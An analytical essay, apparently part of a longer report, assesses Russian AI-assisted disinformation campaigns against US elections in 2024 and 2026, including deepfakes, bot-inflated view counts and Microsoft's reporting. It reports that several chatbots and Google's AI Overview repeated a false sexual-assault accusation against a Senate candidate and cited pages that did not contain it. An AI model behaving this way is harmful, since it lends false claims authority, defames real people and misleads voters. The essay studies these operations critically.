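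These articles mostly provided a steady flow of ordinary news that made DC Weekly look real while it helped launder more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. A video with a human actor could therefore still depend on the AI-written articles around it to seem believable. The study ends a year before the presidential election, so it shows how useful AI was to one of these sites but not how much AI text American voters saw in 2024.

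The Treasury's account suggests that the method continued. The Treasury said that the GRU had directed and paid the Center for Geopolitical Expertise to produce disinformation quickly with generative AI and spread it over at least 100 websites that imitated news outlets and would appear to corroborate one another. The center had built its own server for the AI tools because foreign hosting companies would have blocked it, and the GRU helped pay the rent on the apartment where the server was kept.

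The U.S. Treasury published no evidence for these specific details and didn't say how many articles or videos the server had produced. VIGINUM could not confirm that the GRU was directly involved. The Treasury's description of the websites is easier to believe than the rest because it closely matches what Wack and colleagues had documented at DC Weekly.

### How many AI fakes were there?

Microsoft's published counts cover all hostile states and every subject, so they don't show how many AI fakes Russia aimed at the 2024 election. Klepper (2025) reported for the Associated Press that Microsoft had identified more than 200 instances of states using AI to create fake content in July 2025. This was more than double the number for July 2024, which implies roughly 100 or fewer that month, during the presidential campaign.

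Microsoft (2025) published a chart of these samples in its *Digital Defense Report* and wrote that the use of AI in influence operations had "picked up aggressively" over the previous six months. It now saw "AI-first actors", which relied mainly on AI and tried to flood people with synthetic media instead of impressing them with one spectacular fake. The chart includes only samples that analysts found and assessed, so better detection could explain some of the growth. But a separate assessment by the EU's diplomatic service also pointed to growth. United24 Media's *Russia Scales Up Disinformation Operations With AI, New Report Shows* quoted the service as saying that Russian and Chinese actors had "fully implemented AI tools" to speed up production.

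The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* (2026) reports that MTAC recorded more than 1,000 AI-generated videos made for Storm-1516 in the first quarter of 2026. The article drew on a Bloomberg investigation from April. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, doesn't include that figure but reports that Bloomberg found just over 190 invented stories by the group since August 2023.

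The two numbers are hard to reconcile, because a thousand videos in a quarter would be about 11 a day, whereas Meduza describes new material appearing "almost daily" at the busiest time. The Ukrainian Week also wrote that over 40% of the narratives in the 1,000 videos targeted support for Ukraine and about a third targeted elections. Meduza gives almost the same proportions for the invented stories Bloomberg reported on. The Ukrainian Week may have merged two separate counts, in which case MTAC's thousand videos could include the work of other groups or other countries. The figure is too uncertain to measure Storm-1516's output. Meduza's summary does support the smaller claim that the group was producing stories at twice the previous year's rate and processing its audio and video with AI.

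### Does the argument still hold in 2026?

In 2024 Watts called audiences "remarkably brilliant" at detecting deepfakes, especially of famous people. Microsoft (2026) wrote in its latest *Digital Defense Report* that authentic and synthetic content were becoming harder to tell apart. The fakes that Russian groups spread before the midterm elections of November 2026 suggest that both statements are partly true.

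From early September, a Russian bot network called Matryoshka spread AI-made videos in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and other celebrities appeared to urge Americans not to vote for Democrats. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reported that the network's posts drew almost no likes or reposts, and that fake engagement had inflated their view counts. Based on its views in April 2024, MTAC would have expected videos impersonating very well-known people to get little real engagement.

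Storm-1516 had more success with videos of someone the public didn't know. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, videos appeared on X that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual assault. More than 850,000 people viewed one video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Meduza reports more than 1.3 million views for one post. Researchers at Graphika, Alethea and Clemson University attributed the operation to Storm-1516, and Graphika thought the videos were very likely deepfakes of a student.

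The plot is nearly the same as in the Walz video, with a former or current student making an accusation shortly before an election, but this time the accuser was probably AI-generated. The researchers Bond cited were right that the Russians were reusing old tactics, but AI was now used for a role that Storm-1516 had previously given to people.

MTAC's April argument therefore holds up only in part. A simple, shocking story from a supposed witness still spreads more widely than a celebrity deepfake. But MTAC had treated simple fakes and fully synthetic videos as alternatives, and the Talarico video was apparently both. The tool MTAC warned about was probably available by 2026, and Storm-1516 used it to make the same kind of video as before.

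AI also helped spread the accusation. The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked several chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's own Copilot repeated the false claim. So did Google's AI Overview, which cited pages that didn't mention it.

Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article and once led the ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center, described this as a new way of laundering a story. She explained that in the first hours after a false claim appears, a chatbot may find no reliable reporting on it. She argued that a chatbot's answer gives the claim more authority and a much wider audience than a social media post could. The point about authority is plausible, but NewsGuard's test doesn't show how many voters asked the question. Brandt also thought it was unclear whether Storm-1516 had targeted the chatbots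 or merely benefited from them.

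## Reach, view counts and press coverage

When Microsoft concluded in October 2024 that older, cruder techniques had more "impact and reach" than AI content, its evidence was a count of impressions. "Impact" can mean at least four different things:

- Views and impressions count how often a platform displayed a post. One person can account for several, and a view on X doesn't mean that anyone played the video.
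- Engagement counts what accounts did with the post, such as liking, reposting or replying. Fake accounts can do all of these.
- Belief is whether people who saw the story thought it was true. Measuring it takes a survey or an experiment.
- An effect on votes means that people voted differently, or stayed at home, because of the story.

In the September and October reports, MTAC gave view or impression figures for five Russian videos but no counts of likes, reposts or replies. It described engagement only in general terms. In October, for example, Microsoft wrote that Storm-1679's videos got more engagement on X than on Telegram, and that this demonstrated the group's "ability to reach U.S. audiences". But the Telegram channels were in Russian, so the comparison is weak evidence of reaching Americans, and MTAC didn't estimate how many of the accounts on X were American or even real.

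In the same report, MTAC did assess whether engagement with Chinese content was authentic. It wrote that a campaign against Senator Marsha Blackburn had received "virtually no authentic engagement", while posts about Representative Barry Moore had drawn some engagement from "legitimate online users". Its analysts could evidently tell real users from fake ones, at least roughly, but they published no such assessment of the Russian videos.

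The reports contain very little about whether audiences believed what they saw. In April, Microsoft wrote that it had seen AI content deceive audiences in only a few cases, but it didn't explain how it recognised deception. The experiment by Wack and colleagues measured persuasion, but it used DC Weekly's articles about the invasion of Ukraine, and a lurid accusation against a candidate may affect people quite differently. The millions of views of the hit-and-run video include those of people who didn't believe it and immediately pointed out its flaws.

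MTAC offered no evidence about effects on votes. However, Microsoft (2024) wrote in its October blog post that history had shown that rapidly spread deceptive content "can significantly impact public perception and electoral outcomes". It gave no example, and the accompanying report makes no such claim about outcomes. Showing an effect for even one video would require knowing who saw it and how they would otherwise have voted. Many who saw the hit-and-run story through pro-Trump meme accounts had probably already chosen their candidate.

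### What bots do to a view count

The view counts themselves may be too high. On 16 October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using "an army of bots" to inflate the view counts of invented posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). Drudge Retort's summary, *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts on Fake Videos Ahead of US Midterms* (2026), identifies the campaign as Matryoshka, the network behind that autumn's celebrity deepfakes.

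Matryoshka is the group that Microsoft calls Storm-1679. Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, named the group after the Russian nesting doll because its accounts hide behind one another (The Insider, *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms*, 2026). The Finnish company CheckFirst called it Operation Overload. Recorded Future (2024), a threat intelligence company, matched CheckFirst's operation to Storm-1679 and to Microsoft's election findings of September 2024. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, also treats the three names as one operation in *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025).

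Those September findings include a video of a fake New York billboard, which Microsoft wrote had received more than 100,000 views on X in the four hours after its release on Telegram. By 2026, the network's bots could apparently produce far more views. The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026) reports that Antibot4Navalny's researchers saw Matryoshka posts jump to 200,000 views within an hour and then level off. It also cites a Mother Jones estimate that one post had probably reached only a few thousand users. The article is an AI-written comparison of press coverage, so these figures need caution, but Meduza also reported that fake engagement had inflated the network's view counts.

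A sudden jump in views followed by a plateau is suspicious because real sharing tends to prompt more sharing for a while and then fade. MTAC published only the billboard video's total views after four hours, so the report doesn't show which pattern they followed.

The group may not yet have been buying or generating views in September 2024, when it had just moved its distribution to X, but it was relying heavily on bots by the following spring. *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (Oremus and Jiménez, 2025) describes an analysis of 135 of the group's posts. All but one largely failed to attract attention, and most of their likes and reposts came from a bot network. ISD's analysts found TikTok videos with ten times more likes than views, according to the Odessa Journal, and Bluesky posts that averaged less than one like each.

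Fake engagement is easy to buy. In one experiment, NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, recorded more than 100,000 engagements from over 30,000 fake accounts. On average, the platforms removed just over half of the accounts the researchers identified.

The figure of 100,000 is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the post's human audience in those four hours. The true number could be close to that or a small fraction of it. MTAC dismissed the Harris deepfake, with tens of thousands of views, as having "garnered little online engagement", but if bots supplied most of the billboard post's views, the deepfake may have reached more people.

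The exception among the 135 posts was a fake news video about USAID, the US foreign aid agency, which spread widely among real users when Elon Musk reposted it. Inflated view counts might help a post spread this way by making it look popular, but Oremus and Jiménez's account doesn't show that this is why Musk noticed the video.

Bloomberg's finding gives much less reason to doubt the nearly 5 million views of the Walz video. The video came from Storm-1516, which relies on influencers with real followers, and copies appeared on several platforms. However, Microsoft did not publish a breakdown of the views, and outsiders are now less likely to be able to produce one. DiResta (2026) warned in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that shrinking access to data was making claims about Russian bots harder to check.

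### How the blog posts changed the reports

Microsoft published a short blog post with each report. The posts were less careful, and some of the differences change the meaning.

| Date | In the report | In the blog post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | At least 70 Russia-affiliated "activity sets" | At least 70 "Russian actors" |
| September 2024 | Millions of views for the rally video, no figure for the hit-and-run video | Millions of views for each video |
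| September 2024 | Cyber proxies "perhaps" a more pressing threat | Cyber proxies mentioned briefly, as amplifiers |
| October 2024 | One deepfake of Harris | "Deepfake videos" of Harris, in the plural |
| October 2024 | Nearly 5 million views for the Walz video in under 24 hours | More than 5 million in the first 24 hours |

Not all of these are errors. The Walz video could have had just under 5 million views partway through the 24 hours and more than that by the end. MTAC's October report also gave a figure of "millions of impressions" for the hit-and-run video, so the September post may have used a figure that the September report left out.

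The plural "deepfake videos" is more serious. In the October post, Microsoft wrote that Russian actors "continue to create AI-enhanced deepfake videos about Vice President Harris" and then gave three examples: the video with the cloned voice, the rhinoceros story acted out by an impostor, and the Walz video, whose making was still in dispute. Microsoft didn't distinguish between them, so a reader would naturally take all three for deepfakes. In the next sentence, Microsoft mentioned "both traditional and AI-generated content" but didn't specify which was which. The report had stressed that most Kremlin-backed campaigns still used simple tactics.

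Microsoft wrote in the same post that "most of these videos received minimal engagement". If this refers to the three examples, the rhinoceros story must have been among those that received little, since the Walz video had millions of views. The rhinoceros story had followed the laundering sequence more closely than any other that autumn, so a complete trail of false evidence evidently didn't guarantee an audience.

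The September report and post differed mainly in emphasis. MTAC put cyber proxies in the report's title, meaning hacker groups that present themselves as independent activists but in some cases overlap with Russian intelligence. Such groups disrupted Mississippi's election website during the 2022 midterms. Another, NoName057(16), said it had flooded websites tied to the 2024 European elections with traffic to knock them offline. MTAC described six groups and wrote that they were technically fairly crude but could drive news cycles and disrupt public-facing election infrastructure.

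Microsoft's blog post, by contrast, led with the fake videos and the Harris campaign. It mentioned the proxies in a single sentence about spreading messages and left out their attacks on websites. The post's title refers to "election interference", but the attacks it left out were the part of the report closest to what the ODNI calls interference. A web version of the report has yet another title, *Russia-linked operators engaged in expansive efforts to influence US voters* (2024), but keeps the sentence about the more pressing threat.

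The post's emphasis turned out to be reasonable. In October, MTAC described no attack by these proxies on the 2024 US election and wrote that Russian hacktivists often exaggerate what they have done. By then, the Walz video had the most views of any Russian fake for which MTAC gave a count.

### What journalists kept and changed

In April, several news outlets reported Microsoft's findings accurately. The Record kept the term "activity sets". VOA (2024) reported the full main finding, that Russian campaigns had picked up over 45 days but were moving more slowly than in past elections.

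The Edge Malaysia (2024) changed the meaning of MTAC's finding when it reported that simpler efforts had been "more persuasive" than deepfakes. MTAC had compared views and shares, which don't measure persuasion. Microsoft had encouraged this interpretation, since it also described some kinds of AI content as "more convincing to audiences" without publishing any test of what audiences thought.

Kyiv Independent's *Microsoft says Russian disinformation campaign targeting US election has begun* stated that "U.S. media outlets" picked up the fake whistleblowers' stories. MTAC had mentioned only covertly managed or affiliated websites. The Kyiv Independent's wording suggests that Storm-1516 was fooling real American newsrooms, a much greater success than the one MTAC described. Some of the websites, such as DC Weekly, posed as American outlets, which may explain the confusion.

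Microsoft's report left out the early public doubts about the hit-and-run video, but Swenson included them in a September article for the Associated Press. AAP's October fact check of the Walz video, *Deepfake or cheapfake?*, put the unresolved question in its title, and Williams gave the evidence on both sides.

The label "troll farm" shows how a description can gain authority through repetition. In its September post, Microsoft wrote that "news reports" had identified Storm-1516 as a Kremlin-aligned troll farm. The Associated Press then used the term in its headline about Microsoft tracing the video. By October, Microsoft was calling the group "a Kremlin-aligned troll farm we track as Storm-1516", without mentioning the news reports. Someone comparing Microsoft with the press might think the two had reached the same conclusion independently. Microsoft may have had its own evidence by then,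 but it published none with the label.

### Whether to publicise influence operations

Microsoft said it published the reports to make voters, governments, candidates and parties aware of influence campaigns and "more resilient" against them. Exposure can also lead to practical measures. After the US government acted against ANO Dialog in September 2024, Microsoft suspended more than 20 email accounts the organisation had created. Some accounts of Storm-1852, a Chinese group, disappeared from social media after reports about its activity.

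*Lessons Learned and Questions Unanswered*, a paper on an earlier and more secretive Russian operation called Secondary Infektion, makes a stronger argument for publishing details. It says that once several teams knew the operation's habits, they could use them to find likely new accounts and posts. This made quick exposure more likely and could force the operators to change their behaviour. As evidence, the paper cites a relative lack of English-language content from the second half of 2019, after Facebook attributed the operation to Russia in May. The timing fits, but the operators could have had other reasons for posting less in English.

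Microsoft described Storm-1516's method in April 2024, but the group had sped up by 2026. Knowing the method may still have helped expose individual fakes sooner. US agencies attributed the fake video of destroyed Pennsylvania ballots to Russian actors within a day, partly because of how such actors had behaved before.

In the September report, MTAC advised the media, policymakers and election officials to "be wary of overinflating the threat" of cyber proxies, to avoid "counterproductive amplification". A brief attack on a county's information page changes no ballots, but alarming coverage of it could make people doubt the count. The advice is in tension with MTAC's description of these groups, in the same report, as "one of Russia's most acute threats to the 2024 election". MTAC gave no similar warning about fake videos.

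The case for restraint is at least as strong for Storm-1679, which seeks attention from fact-checkers. CheckFirst found that since August 2023 the group had sent false leads to more than 800 research and media organisations, in effect asking them to investigate its own fakes. Recorded Future concluded that the operation was diverting fact-checkers' resources while spreading pro-Russian propaganda. A debunking may reach people who would never have seen the original. Publicity could also help the operators justify their funding. Experts told Oremus and Jiménez that the single USAID success probably made the whole campaign worthwhile to its funders.

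Researchers and journalists can report on an influence operation without exaggerating its reach. ISD put the word "underwhelming" in the title of its analysis, so even someone who read only the title would learn that the operation had mostly failed. Reporting a raw view count makes an operation look more successful than it was if bots produced the views.

Researchers also have to decide how much of the original material to show. The Insider obtained links to Matryoshka's posts in 2026 but withheld them to avoid spreading the disinformation. MTAC's footnotes linked directly to posts of the Harris deepfake on X and to the billboard video on Telegram. The links gave a few more people a way to find the fakes, but they also let outsiders check some of MTAC's work, which was otherwise difficult. The need for such checks has grown since 2024. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*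 (2026), DiResta, who helped run a project on misinformation in the 2020 election, described how the US had dismantled public bodies that exposed foreign influence, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center.
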